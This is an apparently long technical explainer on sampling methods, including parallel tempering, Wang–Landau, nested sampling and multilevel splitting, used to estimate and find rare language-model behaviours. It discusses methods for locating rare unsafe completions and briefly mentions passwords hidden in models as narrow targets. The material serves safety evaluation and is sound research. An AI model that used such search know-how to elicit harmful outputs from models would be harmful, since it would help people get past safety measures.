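Raising a density to a power below 1 flattens it without moving the peaks. For the two Gaussians, a power of 1/5, or temperature 5, raises the density at the midpoint from 0.0000075 of the peak to 0.0000075^(1/5) = 0.09 of the peak. The chain on whole numbers then takes about 460 steps to get from 5 to −5, instead of 1.4 million.

The hot chain samples the wrong distribution, so parallel tempering runs it alongside a cold one, which keeps the original target, and occasionally proposes that they exchange positions. Suppose the chains have temperatures t₁ and t₂ and are at x and y. The Metropolis–Hastings rule, applied to the pair, gives

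probability of swapping = min(1, [q(y)/q(x)]^(1/t₁ − 1/t₂)).

With t₁ = 1 and t₂ = 5, the exponent is 0.8. If the cold chain is at 5 and the hot one is at −4, then q(y)/q(x) = 0.61 and they swap with probability 0.67. The swap moves the cold chain to the other mode without it passing through the valley. If the hot chain is at 0 instead, the probability is 0.00008, so a swap almost never puts the cold chain in the valley.

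In many dimensions, two temperatures aren't enough. For a d-dimensional Gaussian mode at temperature t, the log density at a typical point is about d · t/2 below the peak. With 512 dimensions, the width of Wu and Hilton's models, this gap is 256 for the cold chain (t = 1) and 1,280 for the hot one (t = 5). The chance of a swap is then about exp(−0.8 × 1,024), which is effectively zero.

Chains at intermediate temperatures fill the gap between the hot and cold chains. Łatuszyński and colleagues recommend spacing the temperatures so that neighbouring chains accept about 23% of swaps. For Gaussian modes in d dimensions, this means a ratio of roughly 1 + 2.4/√d between neighbouring temperatures. Covering the range from 1 to 5 then takes about 17 temperatures in 512 dimensions and about 70 in the 10,240 dimensions of a 20-token soft prompt. A position moves up and down this ladder at random, so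 the number of swaps it needs to reach the cold chain grows with the square of the number of temperatures. If the user tunes the ladder well, alternating swap attempts between two fixed sets of neighbouring pairs can make that number grow roughly in proportion to the number of temperatures instead.

For text, it also matters which part of q the searcher flattens. At a very high temperature, q^(1/t) becomes almost uniform over all token sequences, nearly all of which are gibberish. If the searcher flattens only the factor exp(s(x)/T), q approaches the reference distribution p instead. If p is a language model, the hottest chain can then draw a new, fluent prompt from it at every step. *BayesPO* (2026) applies parallel tempering to prompts, with gradient-guided token proposals. Its target combines the probability of the desired outputs on a set of examples with the fluency of the prompt.

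Tempering also has trouble with narrow peaks, because flattening the distribution takes probability away from them. Suppose two Gaussian modes each hold half the probability, but one has half the variance of the other. At temperature 5, the narrow mode is about 7,000 times less probable than the wide one in 32 dimensions, and about 50 million times less probable in 64. If the hot chain never visits the narrow mode, it can't pass points from that mode to the cold chain.

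Łatuszyński and colleagues tested several samplers on a mixture of this kind. Their random-walk chain found only one of the two modes in four or more dimensions. Parallel tempering with five adaptive temperatures did well up to 32 dimensions but performed much worse in 64, where JAMS remained accurate. JAMS first runs an optimiser from many starting points to make a list of modes, estimates the shape of each, and then combines small steps with jumps between the listed modes.

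JAMS can measure the relative probabilities of the regions that the climbs have found, which repeated climbs alone can't do. However, it can still easily miss regions that the climbs didn't find. Most methods of this type also need a continuous space, so they suit soft prompts and activations better than tokens.

A simpler way to combine information is to use positions pooled from many chains to shape the proposals. *From Continuous Dynamics to Practical Gradient-Based Samplers* (2026) reports that this can substantially reduce trapping. For chains split evenly between peaks at −5 and 5, the pooled standard deviation is 5.1. If a chain's steps had that standard deviation, about one proposal in 44 from either peak would land within 1 of the other. But chains that all began at 5 would have a pooled standard deviation of only 1, so the method mainly helps a chain reach peaks that other chains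 have already found.

### Flattening the scores

Wang–Landau sampling makes a chain spend equal time at every level of the score. Physicists developed it to count the arrangements of a system at each energy. It works like this:

1. Divide the range of scores into bins, and give each bin an estimate S of the logarithm of the number of inputs in it. All the estimates start at zero.
2. Propose a change from x to y, and accept it with probability min(1, exp(S_x − S_y) · k(x | y)/k(y | x)), where S_x and S_y are the estimates for the bins of x and y.
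3. Add a small amount to the estimate for the bin where the chain now is.
4. Once the chain has visited all the bins about equally often, halve that amount and start a new count of visits, keeping the estimates.

Each visit to a bin makes the chain less likely to return to it, which pushes the chain towards scores it has rarely visited. The differences between the bins' final estimates give the relative numbers of inputs in the bins.

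In the toy landscape of two hills, 98.9% of the square lies below the threshold. With one bin for scores below the threshold and one for scores above, the chain would spend half its time above. It would also drop below the threshold often, giving it more chances to cross to another hill. But equal time in every bin doesn't mean that the chain has visited every region. Hill A rises to 10 and hill B only to 8, so a chain that stayed on hill A could visit every bin equally often without ever reaching B.

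*Gradient-based Wang-Landau Algorithm* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2023) applied the method to neural networks that classify handwritten digits as 0 or 1, to find how many of all possible images produce each value of the classifier's logit. Changing one pixel at random tends to keep a chain among images of noise, so the paper used Gibbs-With-Gradients to propose changes that would lead to rarer outputs.

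They first checked the method on black-and-white images of 5 × 5 pixels. There are only 2²⁵ (about 34 million) such images, so they could run the classifier on every one. After rescaling, the sampler's histogram almost exactly matched the true one.

The next classifier took 28 × 28 pixel images with 256 levels of grey and was 97.8% accurate on test images. The gradient-based sampler covered logits from about −55 to 18 within two rounds. Ordinary Wang–Landau sampling covered only −55 to −53 in 60 million steps, which took about ten days.

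Most possible images had logits near −55, whereas the test images lay between −20 and 12. Liu and colleagues estimated that images with a logit of −20 were e²⁰⁰⁰ times rarer than the most common kind, and those with a logit of 18 were e⁵⁵⁰⁰ times rarer. The second figure can't be right, because there are only 256⁷⁸⁴ (about e⁴³⁴⁷) possible images, so even a single image is at most e⁴³⁴⁷ times rarer than any group. The bins may still be in the correct order, but the 5 × 5 check evidently doesn't guarantee accurate counts on larger images.

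Liu and colleagues also collected 200 images from each five-logit-wide band, with 50,000 pixel changes between images. They saw no recognisable digit among the hundreds they inspected, even at logits typical of real digits. Images with higher logits tended to have blacker backgrounds, which suggests that the classifier relies heavily on the background. Their reference distribution gives every possible image equal weight, and almost all possible images are noise. A distribution concentrated on handwriting would give recognisable digits far more weight.

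A larger classifier, ResNet-18, was harder to sample. The chain moved from logits of −220 to about −33 and then reached an apparent cliff, so the researchers sampled the range from −30 to 20 separately. They say this run had not converged and draw no conclusions from its histogram. They also have not proved that the combined algorithm converges.

### Rare completions from a language model

*Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models* (Dorman, Gillman and colleagues, 2026) uses MCMC to sample a language model's completions of a fixed prompt. Its results therefore concern rare outputs, not different inputs that elicit the same output. The sampling method would carry over to prompts if a language model generated them and the score measured the behaviour each one elicited.

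The model was TinyStories-8M, a small model trained on children's stories. The prompt was the opening of a story about a rhinoceros in a forest, and each completion had 100 tokens. One score was the automated readability index (ARI), which uses word and sentence length to estimate the reading age a text requires. A story for small children should rarely have a high ARI. The other was the log-probability of the completion.

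Each step cuts the completion at a random point, keeps the part before the cut and has the model write a new ending. Because the endings come from the model itself, the model's probabilities cancel, as they did when "barking" came from the language model. For completions of equal length, only the scores matter:

a(x→y) = min(1, exp([s(y) − s(x)]/T)).

In a worked example from Dorman and colleagues' conference slides, the chain accepts a change that raises the ARI from −3.86 to 2.26, as it does any increase. The next proposal would lower the ARI to 0.91 and has an acceptance probability of 0.87, which corresponds to T = 10. The random number drawn is 0.94, which is above 0.87, so the chain keeps the old text. The rule doesn't use the model's weights or token probabilities, so the method also works on models available only through an online service.

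The researchers ran each chain through ten settings, each favouring extreme scores more strongly than the last, for 40,000 steps per setting. They used separate chains for high and low scores. Weighting each completion by p(x)/q(x) corrects for the bias toward extreme scores. For example, at T = 1, a text with an ARI of 14 gets 1/22,000 of the weight of a text with an ARI of 4.

To combine all the settings, write the jth distribution as p(x) · exp(b_j · s(x))/Z_j, where b_j is the strength of its preference, and let α_j be its share of the pooled samples. Each completion then gets the weight

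w(x) = 1 / Σ_j [α_j · exp(b_j · s(x)) / Z_j].

Each Z_j is unknown, but it is an average that we can estimate from the same weighted samples. A standard method called MBAR solves for all the Z_j together. It requires neighbouring distributions to overlap, so that their samples share some range of scores.

For comparison, Dorman and colleagues drew 4.2 million completions directly from the model, using about as many tokens as the chains did. None of these completions had many of the extreme scores. The combined chains gave estimates across the range, and in the tails their confidence intervals were much narrower relative to the estimates.

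The slides report probabilities as low as 10⁻¹⁴ from about a million samples, a claimed 10⁸-fold improvement over direct sampling. That factor compares the smallest probabilities the two methods can detect, not their accuracy. One hit among the paper's 4.2 million direct samples would correspond to a probability of 2.4 × 10⁻⁷, so the ratio in the paper's experiment is closer to 2.4 × 10⁷. Direct sampling also can't confirm estimates that small. When the researchers doubled the chain length, some estimates in the tails changed by nearly 100%. They conclude that those values are probably of the right order of magnitude, which seems fair.

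Most hard-to-read texts had a fairly low probability, but the chains also unexpectedly found some with extremely high ARI scores and a high probability. These were often highly repetitive, and one consisted largely of the syllable "ru" repeated dozens of times. Chains with a strong preference for high ARI often got stuck in such texts. Dorman and colleagues suggest parallel tempering as a remedy but did not test it.

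Regrowing only the end of a text also makes the beginning hard to change. In a 100-token completion, only about 5% of cuts come early enough to replace the fifth token. Such a cut discards almost everything that gave the text its high score, so the chain will probably reject the new version. A chain may therefore explore many endings to one opening but few other openings. The researchers propose using models that can rewrite the middle of a text.

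The method also needs a score that changes gradually, since a yes-or-no score can't guide the chain. For yes-or-no behaviours, Dorman and colleagues recommend a smoother substitute, such as a count of words associated with unsafe text, but the substitute may miss unsafe texts that don't use those words.

### Why one mode can look like convergence

A chain that stays within a single mode can look as though it has converged, whether or not other modes exist. Its average settles down, it accepts a reasonable share of proposals, and the second half of the run looks like the first.

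Running several chains helps only if they start in different places. The Gelman–Rubin statistic is roughly 1 plus the variance of the chains' averages divided by the variance within a chain. Dorman and colleagues used it to discard samples from any setting where it reached 1.1. Suppose four chains on the two Gaussians run for 10,000 steps each. If two start at −5 and two at 5, the statistic will be about 34, far above that cutoff. If all four start at 5, there is about a 97% chance that none of them reaches −5, in which case the statistic will be close to 1.

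Starting the chains at random points doesn't guarantee a warning either. In the toy landscape, hill B's basin covers 5% of the square. If each chain stays on the hill whose basin it started in, there is a 60% chance that ten chains all end up on hill A, in which case comparing them won't reveal that they missed hill B.

Dorman and colleagues computed the statistic from the score, which makes sense for estimating how often each score occurs. But chains in different regions can have the same distribution of scores. In the Gaussian example, q(x) has the same distribution around −5 as around 5, so a statistic based on q(x) would be close to 1 even if two chains were stuck in each mode. Someone looking for distinct regions should therefore also monitor features of the inputs, such as their topic or the activations they produce.

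The surest check for stuck chains is to start them in regions already found by other methods and see whether they move between those regions. If they do, the time they spend in each region estimates its relative probability. If they don't, each chain can still be used to describe its own region, but not to compare the regions' probabilities. Nested sampling often uses MCMC to generate new points, so it can have the same problem.

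## How does nested sampling keep several regions in play, and when does it lose one?

A chain on hill A rarely reaches hill B because it has to cross the valley between them. Nested sampling first scatters many points over the landscape, then gradually rules out the low ground. By the time it rules out the valley, both hills usually have points on them. John Skilling introduced the method in 2004 to compute difficult integrals in statistics, and cosmologists soon adopted it.

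### The algorithm

With a behaviour score s(x) and a reference distribution p(x), a run goes like this:

1. Draw K live points from p and compute their scores.
2. Discard the live point with the lowest score, but keep a record of it. Its score becomes the new cutoff.
3. Draw a replacement from p, restricted to inputs that score above the cutoff.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until every live point scores above the threshold τ.

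The K survivors are then a random sample from the part of p above the threshold. In statistics, the score is usually the likelihood of some data, and a run continues until the remaining points could hardly change the integral. A searcher who wants every region should instead stop at τ. In the toy landscape, hill B rises only to 8, so a run continued past a cutoff of 8 would correctly discard every point on it.

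Step 2 uses only the order of the scores, so cubing every score would give the same run. Parallel tempering depends on the sizes of the differences between scores and needs a well-spaced set of temperatures. Ashton, Bernstein and colleagues (2022), in *Nested Sampling for physical scientists*, count the absence of a temperature schedule among nested sampling's main advantages.

### How fast the volume shrinks

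Let X(c) be the probability that a draw from p scores above c, which is the volume that remains at cutoff c. X starts at 1, and in the toy landscape it is 0.011 at the threshold of 7. The algorithm never measures X directly, but it can estimate how much each step reduces it. *Nested Sampling* (Martino and Llorente, 2026) gives the full derivation.

Take a single random draw x. X(s(x)) is the share of the reference distribution that scores higher than x. A random draw is equally likely to land at any percentile, so this share is uniformly distributed between 0 and 1, as long as no two inputs tie. The lowest-scoring of K draws has the largest share, t. For t to be at most u, all K shares must be at most u, so

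P(t ≤ u) = u^K.

The density of t is therefore K · t^(K−1), and the average of its logarithm is

∫₀¹ ln t · K · t^(K−1) dt = −1/K.

Discarding the worst point thus shrinks the volume by a factor of about exp(−1/K). After the replacement, the K live points are again independent draws from what remains, so the same calculation applies to the next step. The logarithms add up, and after i steps

X_i ≈ exp(−i/K),

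with an error of about √i/K in ln X_i.

With 100 live points, a run reaches a volume of 0.011 after about 451 steps, and the estimate is typically off by about 21%. Reaching a behaviour with a probability of one in a billion takes about 2,070 steps, with a typical error of a factor of 1.6. Random sampling would need billions of draws to match that accuracy.

Some authors replace exp(−1/K) with the average of t itself, K/(K+1), and others replace it with 1 − 1/K. After 451 steps, K/(K+1) gives 0.0112, exp(−1/K) gives 0.0110 and 1 − 1/K gives 0.0108. Martino and Llorente see no clear need for the exponential when the exact average is available, but the difference is tiny compared with the 21% error.

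A run with K live points needs about K × H steps. H is the information gain, which measures how much narrower the target distribution is than the reference distribution, in nats (natural-logarithm units). If the target is p restricted to inputs above the threshold, H = ln(1/P), where P is the total probability of those inputs under p. For the toy landscape, H = ln(1/0.011) ≈ 4.5. The typical error in the logarithm of the volume is √(H/K), so using four times as many live points halves the error but quadruples the number of steps.

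The derivation doesn't involve the number of regions, their shapes or the number of dimensions, but all three affect how hard it is to draw a replacement in step 3.

### What the discarded points are for

Each discarded point represents the shell of volume that its step removed, w_i = X_{i−1} − X_i. Weighting each point in proportion to w_i · exp(s_i/T) turns the points into a sample from the softer target q(x) ∝ p(x) · exp(s(x)/T). The sum of these weights estimates Z, the normalising constant that MCMC avoids computing. The live points left at the end share the remaining volume equally.

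Here are the first three steps of an invented run with five live points:

| Step | Discarded score | Remaining volume | Shell | Weight at T = 1 | Weight at T = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.4 | 0.82 | 0.18 | 0.27 | 0.19 |
| 2 | 1.1 | 0.67 | 0.15 | 0.45 | 0.17 |
| 3 | 1.9 | 0.55 | 0.12 | 0.81 | 0.15 |

The third point counts three times as much as the first at T = 1, despite its smaller shell, but less than the first at T = 10. One run therefore provides samples at every temperature. It also estimates the volume above every cutoff it passes, so a searcher who later prefers a threshold of 6 to 7 doesn't have to run the search again.

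### Why a population can hold several modes

The pass between hills A and B is at height 5. While the cutoff is below 5, the allowed ground is a single piece, and the live points spread over all of it. Once the cutoff rises above 5, the ground splits in two. If B holds 1/11 of the remaining volume then, a run with 100 live points has about nine of them on B. Those points arrived while the allowed ground was still connected, so none of them had to cross a valley.

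A single chain would be on one hill or the other at that point and would probably stay there. A hundred random draws from p would have a 90% chance of missing the part of B above the threshold, which has an area of only 0.001. Nested sampling does better because it reaches B while B is still broad, then continues sampling there as the threshold rises.

Ashton and colleagues give a rule of thumb that a run with a population of K points and a remaining volume of X reliably finds only modes with a volume greater than about X/K. A mode's size matters most when it separates from the rest, so a hill with wide lower slopes is easy to find even if its top is tiny. The same is true for a hill climber.

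All this assumes that step 3 draws from everything above the cutoff. The simplest way is to draw from p until a point scores high enough, but each replacement then takes 1/X draws on average. A run with 100 live points would need about 9,000 draws to reach a volume of 0.011, and about 100 billion to reach one in a billion. Practical versions use the current live points to guide sampling. Region samplers put a boundary around them and pick new points inside it, and step samplers start a short MCMC chain from one of them.

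### How MultiNest follows separate modes

MultiNest, a region sampler, comes from astronomy. Feroz, Hobson and Bridges (2008), in *MultiNest*, first rescale the space to a unit cube in which the reference distribution is uniform. They then cover the live points with ellipsoids, which are stretched spheres:

1. Put one ellipsoid around all the points.
2. Split the points into two clusters with an ellipsoid around each, and move points between clusters to reduce the ellipsoids' total volume.
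3. Keep the split if the two ellipsoids are smaller in total than the original, or if the original had more than twice the volume that its points should occupy.
4. Repeat the procedure within each cluster.

The points should occupy an estimated volume of exp(−i/K), so the software enlarges any ellipsoid that is smaller than its share of this volume. It then draws new points from inside the ellipsoids until one scores above the cutoff. In typical astrophysics and particle physics problems, 20% to 30% of these draws succeed.

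A single mode can take several ellipsoids to cover. When Feroz and colleagues spread 1,000 points evenly through a ring-shaped region, the procedure covered it with 23 overlapping ellipsoids. MultiNest therefore groups ellipsoids that overlap, directly or through a series of others. If the overlaps link all 23, the ring correctly counts as one mode. If some ellipsoids have no link to the rest, MultiNest splits the live points into separate groups and counts each group that is still unsplit at the end of the run as a mode.

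This grouping solved a problem with an earlier version. Feroz and Hobson's *Multimodal nested sampling* (2007) reported that that version's clusters could change appreciably from one step to the next, which made it impossible to follow a mode and measure its weight.

A mode's weight is the sum of the weights of its points, plus a share of the weight of the points discarded before it separated. If nine of 100 live points were on B at the split, B receives 9% of that earlier weight. The weights of all the modes then add up to the total for the whole run. If the run stops at τ with nine of 100 live points on B and a remaining volume of 0.011, B's estimated probability is 0.011 × 0.09, or about 0.001.

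The 2008 paper describes a single population in which the groups serve as labels. *Mode Collapse in Nested Sampling* (Buchner, 2026) describes a further safeguard in MultiNest. When the software finds well-separated clusters, it estimates the volume of each and starts a separate run in it, so small modes no longer compete with large ones for live points. The software turns this safeguard off when the user selects importance nested sampling, a variant that also uses the rejected draws.

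Ellipsoids can fit the space above the cutoff poorly. If they leave out part of it, no replacement point can be drawn from that part, and the volume estimates will also be wrong. *A Next-Generation Exoplanet Atmospheric Retrieval Framework for Transmission Spectroscopy (NEXOTRANS)* (2025) cites work by Dittmann that found biases in MultiNest when the boundary of the allowed space isn't ellipsoidal.

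### How UltraNest adds points

Buchner (2023), in *Nested sampling methods*, reviews the field and describes his own software, UltraNest. One of its region samplers puts a small ellipsoid around every live point. To choose the size, it repeatedly leaves out some of the points and checks that ellipsoids around the others would cover them. It groups live points that lie inside each other's ellipsoids into the same cluster.

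When UltraNest detects several modes during a run, it can also add live points until each mode has a set minimum. If the minimum is 40 and B holds 1/11 of the remaining volume, this takes about 440 live points in total. Each step then shrinks the volume by a factor of exp(−1/440), so the run slows down but the volume estimate stays valid.

MultiNest can instead reduce the number of points during a run. Feroz and colleagues suggest starting with many points to detect all the modes and using fewer later, because they expect fewer isolated regions at higher scores. This saves time but leaves fewer points on each remaining mode.

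### The random walk that empties a mode

A mode can disappear from the population even after the run has found it. Buchner's 2026 paper analyses samplers that begin each replacement from a randomly chosen live point. If that point is on hill B and the chain can't cross the valley, the replacement will be on B too.

Suppose i of the K live points are on B. The discarded point comes from B with probability i/K, and so does the starting point for its replacement. The number on B therefore changes as follows:

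- it rises by one with probability (i/K)(1 − i/K)
- it falls by one with the same probability
- otherwise it stays the same.

With nine of 100 points on B, the number on B has an 8.2% chance of rising and the same chance of falling. It has no tendency to return to nine, so it drifts. If it reaches zero, no replacement can start on B, so the run has lost B for good. Geneticists use almost the same model, the Moran process, to study how a gene with no effect on survival can still die out by chance.

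The analysis assumes that:

- there are exactly two modes
- their shares of the remaining volume, p and 1 − p, stay fixed
- the sampler draws faithfully from the ground above the cutoff
- no chain ever returns to an empty mode
- the score rises equally steeply in both modes.

The last assumption overstates the risk of losing a steeper mode, because fewer of its points lie just above the cutoff. A mode with gentler slopes loses points faster than the model predicts. Buchner thinks the algorithm is right to remove such a mode, because it is a poorer explanation of the data. Someone looking for every region above a threshold would still want to know about it, which is another reason to stop at τ and keep the discarded points.

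Buchner calculated the probability of collapse for populations of 40 to 1,000 and for shares of 50%, 5% and 1%. Given that both modes had points at the start, it reached 50% after between one and three times K² × min(p, 1 − p) steps. A full run takes about K × H steps. Keeping the run shorter than the time to collapse gives the rule

K ≳ H / min(p, 1 − p).

At around this number of live points, the search is about as likely to lose a mode as to keep it, so K should be several times larger. For the toy landscape, H is about 4.5 and p is 1/11, which gives a minimum of about 50 live points.

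The table applies the random walk to hill B. The first column of percentages gives the chance, (10/11)^K, that B has no live points when the hills separate. The other columns give the chance that B has none by the end of the run, under two assumptions about how much the volume shrinks after the split.

| Live points | At the split | At the end, if the volume then shrinks to a third | At the end, if the hills were separate from the start |
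|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 39% | 62% | 81% |
| 50 | 0.9% | 10% | 41% |
| 100 | 0.007% | 1% | 18% |
| 200 | under 0.001% | 0.01% | 3% |

Fifty points are almost certain to include at least one in B when the hills separate, but in the worst case they later lose B 41% of the time. The timing of the separation matters a great deal because the drift begins only then.

The drift also affects the estimated weights of modes that survive. With 100 live points and a threefold shrinkage after the split, B typically ends with nine points, give or take five. B's estimated probability could easily be half or one and a half times the true value, even though the estimate for the two hills together is much more accurate.

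Buchner considers accidental collapse very rare in ordinary use. Typical problems have an information gain of 10 to 1,000 nats, so keeping a mode with a 10% share would require 100 to 10,000 live points. If the modes are separate for only 5% of the steps, the upper figure falls to 500, which is close to the number people already use.

Rare model behaviours can require more live points and model calls. For a behaviour with a probability of one in a billion, H is 20.7. If one region holds 1% of the volume and separates early, the rule gives 2,070 live points, and a fourfold margin raises that to about 8,300. The run would then take about 170,000 replacements. Even with only one model call per replacement, that is more than twice the 65,536 calls that Wu and Hilton allowed their methods.

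The evidence for collapse is still theoretical. In his 2023 review, Buchner wrote that nobody had clearly demonstrated the loss of modes and that he knew of no published test problem prone to it. The 2026 paper computes the random walk exactly but doesn't report an actual run that lost a mode. MultiNest's separate runs and UltraNest's extra points should both make collapse less likely, provided their clustering detects the modes.

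### Narrow peaks

Safeguards do not help with a peak that no live point has landed on. Buchner's review quotes Skilling: "It is impossible to find a flag pole in the Atlantic ocean."

Hill C, which has a flat top and almost vertical sides, is a wide flag pole with a base area of 0.011. If C stands on very low ground, it separates from the rest almost immediately, and there is a 33% chance that none of 100 live points is on it. With 400 points, the chance is about 1%.

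After a miss, whether the run finds C depends on how it draws replacement points. When the remaining volume has shrunk to 0.1, C makes up about 11% of it, so a sampler that draws fresh points from p would soon find C. A sampler that starts every chain from an existing live point probably never would, and neither would a region sampler whose boundary excludes C.

Nothing in a run shows that it has missed a region. Martino and Llorente point out that a stable estimate doesn't show that the unexplored part is negligible, because a narrow peak may turn up late or not at all. The two-token passwords that Graham and colleagues hid in their models are much narrower peaks, which a live point could hit only by luck.

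### Tied scores

The volume estimate assumes that no two inputs have the same score. That assumption fails badly when the score is 1 if the behaviour is present and 0 if it is absent.

Suppose the behaviour has a probability of 0.001 and the run has 100 live points. There is a 90% chance that all of them score 0. The algorithm discards one and looks for a replacement that scores above 0, which means the replacement must show the behaviour. Finding one by random draws takes 1,000 attempts on average. The algorithm then records that the volume has shrunk by 1%, although it has fallen from 1 to 0.001.

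Buchner's review describes a correction by Fowlie, Handley and Su for live points that tie for the lowest score. The algorithm discards all the tied points before drawing any replacements, and each removal multiplies the volume by a factor that depends on how many points are left. If 97 of 100 points tie, the factors are 99/100, 98/99 and so on down to 3/4, and their product is 3/100, the share of live points that scored higher.

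The correction fixes the volume estimate but does not guide the search. If all 100 points score 0, the estimate is zero and no live points remain. The remedy is a graded score, such as Wu and Hilton's logit difference.

Estimating a graded score from a few answers can reintroduce ties. An elicitation probability based on 50 answers per prompt has only 51 possible values, and for a rare behaviour nearly all prompts will score 0. A prompt that scored highly by luck also stays in the population until the cutoff passes its inflated score, so the live points gradually fill up with lucky prompts. The survivors need retesting, as the winners in an archive do.

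### Replacement chains that stay too close

A step sampler runs an MCMC chain for every replacement, so it has the difficulties of MCMC each time. The chain starts at a live point and accepts only moves that keep the score above the cutoff. It accepts all such moves if the reference distribution p is uniform, and otherwise also applies the usual correction for p. After a set number of moves, the chain's last position becomes the new live point.

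If the chain is too short, the new point is a near-copy of the one it started from. The population then has fewer than K independent points, and the volume estimate is less reliable than it appears. UltraNest can automatically lengthen its chains until they travel further than the typical distance between live points. Longer chains help the points spread out within a mode, but they may still not cross a gap between modes.

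Some moves let a chain jump between modes. One takes the difference between two other live points and adds it to the current point. If those two points lie in different modes, the jump may carry the chain from one mode to the other. Veitch and Vecchio used this move in a sampler, but according to Buchner's review, they still saw errors on one problem with chains of 1,000 steps. Another method first lists the modes and then lets the chain switch between them, much as JAMS does. Both kinds of jump help only with modes that an earlier search has reached.

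Live points don't compete if each one runs in its own search. Griffiths and Wales ran 20,000 independent searches with one live point each, then worked out which had ended in the same mode. No search can replace another, so the random walk between modes doesn't arise. But no search can use information from the others about the shape of the landscape either.

Fowlie and colleagues also devised a check on the replacements. If each new point is a proper random draw, it is equally likely to take any rank among the scores of the live points, so too many low or high ranks show that the draws are faulty. However, like a Gelman–Rubin statistic computed from scores, the check can't detect the loss of one of two hills with identical score distributions.

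### High dimension

Region samplers quickly become impractical as the number of dimensions, D, grows. Ashton and colleagues illustrate this with a cube-shaped region of side 1. The smallest sphere that contains it has a diameter of √D. In two dimensions, the sphere (a circle) has 1.6 times the volume of the cube. The ratio is about 250 in ten dimensions and about 250,000 in 20, where only about one draw in 250,000 from the sphere would land inside the cube. They consider region samplers practical up to about 20 dimensions. In Buchner's experience, MultiNest begins to break down near 30.

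Step samplers scale better because they don't have to enclose the region. In D dimensions, the number of moves needed to reach an independent point grows roughly as D² for a random walk, and between D and D^1.25 for slice sampling, which picks a random position along a line through the current point. Total computation also rises because a target in more dimensions usually has a larger information gain. Buchner's review reports measured computation proportional to D³ for one slice sampler. At that rate, searching one layer's 512 activations would take about 17,000 times as much computation as searching 20 dimensions, and searching a 20-token soft prompt, with 10,240 dimensions, would take about 130 million times as much.

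These are only rough guides. Ashton and colleagues argue that the difficulty comes from the amount of compression from the reference distribution to the target, not from the number of dimensions. If a behaviour depends on only a few directions in activation space, H can be small even when D is large, although the sampler still has to move through all D dimensions.

Nested sampling can handle many more dimensions when the score has special structure. *Nested Sampling with Slice-within-Gibbs* (Yallup, 2026) reports runs with about 2,500 dimensions on statistical models of many similar objects, such as galaxies. The score in these models is a sum with one term per object. When a move changes one object's parameters, the sampler recomputes only that term and checks whether the new total is still above the cutoff. For J objects, the computation per replacement then scales roughly as J instead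 of J².

A language model's behaviour score doesn't split up this way, because changing one token can affect the processing of every token after it. Yallup's method would have to recompute the whole score for every move, which would remove its advantage.

Nested sampling can also work directly on text, even though text is discrete, because it needs only a reference distribution to draw from and a way to make moves. If the reference distribution is a language model, the chain can regenerate part of a prompt and accept the result whenever it scores above the cutoff. The ellipsoids of MultiNest and UltraNest have no direct equivalent for text, so the searcher would need another way to group the live points into modes, such as by similarity of meaning or of activations.

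The search would still take a lot of computation, because each step discards only one point. Replacing r points at a time lets a computer process them in parallel, but increases the error by a factor of about √r when r is much smaller than K. Multilevel splitting replaces a large fraction of the population at each level.

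## What have level-by-level methods shown in language models?

Multilevel splitting replaces so much of its population at once that its cutoff rises in a few large jumps. Au and Beck published the version called subset simulation in 2001 to estimate small probabilities of failure in engineering. In 2026, researchers applied splitting to language models, over activations and over prompts.

### A product of larger probabilities

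Choose rising levels L₁ < L₂ < … < L_m = τ. An input that scores above the threshold τ also scores above every lower level, so

P(s > τ) = P(s > L₁) · P(s > L₂ | s > L₁) · … · P(s > τ | s > L_{m−1}).

The left side may be far too small to estimate directly, but each factor on the right can be large. A typical run goes like this:

1. Draw N points from the reference distribution and compute their scores.
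2. Set the next level so that a chosen fraction of the points, such as a tenth, lies above it.
3. Discard the rest, and copy the survivors until there are N points again.
4. Move the copies with MCMC chains that reject any step below the level.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 until the level reaches τ, then multiply the surviving fractions.

If a tenth of the points survive each of six levels, the estimated probability is 0.1⁶, or one in a million. With 1,000 points, the run computes 1,000 scores for the first level and 900 for each of the other five, since the 100 survivors already have scores, for a total of 5,500. If all the points were independent, the typical error would be √(6 × 0.9/100), or about 23%. Random sampling would need about 18.5 million draws for the same accuracy. In practice the error is larger because copies resemble each other.

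Nested sampling uses theory to estimate the volume that each discarded point removes, whereas splitting estimates the remaining volume from the fraction of points that survive. But a nested sampling run that draws its replacements directly from the reference distribution can also estimate the remaining volume from its acceptance rate, as Martino and Llorente point out. And if splitting discards only one of n points per level, it multiplies its volume estimate by (n − 1)/n each time, which is almost the same factor that nested sampling uses.

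To estimate a probability of one in a million with an error of 23%, nested sampling needs about 256 live points and 3,500 replacements. If each replacement takes only one evaluation, that is somewhat fewer evaluations than splitting needs. But nested sampling makes its replacements one at a time, whereas splitting can run 100 chains in parallel, which suits a language model that processes prompts in batches.

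A search of preprints found no study that runs nested sampling itself over a language model's prompts, though one search can't rule out such a study. It found only general papers on the method and applications in physics.

### Estimating the probability of one token

The usual benchmark for rare outputs, by Wu and Hilton, involves estimating how often a random input makes a small model output a chosen token. For each of three models and eight reference distributions, they picked 256 tokens, some with probabilities as low as one in a billion. None of their four estimators uses splitting.

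Two of them are importance samplers, which draw prompts from a distribution q that favours the chosen token and weight each success by p(x)/q(x). Independent Token Gradient Importance Sampling (ITGIS) draws the token at each position i separately, from

q_i(x_i) ∝ p_i(x_i) · exp(s_i(x_i)/T),

where s_i(x_i) is the average effect of token x_i on the chosen token's logit, according to the gradient. That average runs over inputs drawn from q, which itself depends on s_i, so ITGIS refines the two in turn.

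Drawing each token independently works poorly when a behaviour has several regions. Suppose a 20-token input triggers the behaviour if it consists entirely of one word or entirely of another, but not if it mixes them. If q gives each word half the probability at every position, only about one draw in 500,000 will be unmixed. Concentrating q on one word avoids this problem but misses the other region.

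Metropolis–Hastings Importance Sampling (MHIS) instead scores the whole input by the chosen token's logit, so it can exploit combinations of tokens, such as when the logit is high only if the last two tokens match. It samples with an MCMC chain whose proposals are modelled on GCG, and this chain can stay in the first region it enters.

Both importance samplers return zero if they never find an input that triggers the token. Quadratic Logit Decomposition (QLD) avoids this by working with activations recorded just before the output step. It rescales the activations so that their spread is equal in every direction, then finds the shortest vector that produces the token. It splits each activation vector into a part a along that vector's direction and a remainder b that is uncorrelated with a. QLD then combines every a with every b, which turns 65,536 recorded vectors into about 4.3 billion synthetic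 ones, and reports the fraction that would produce the token.

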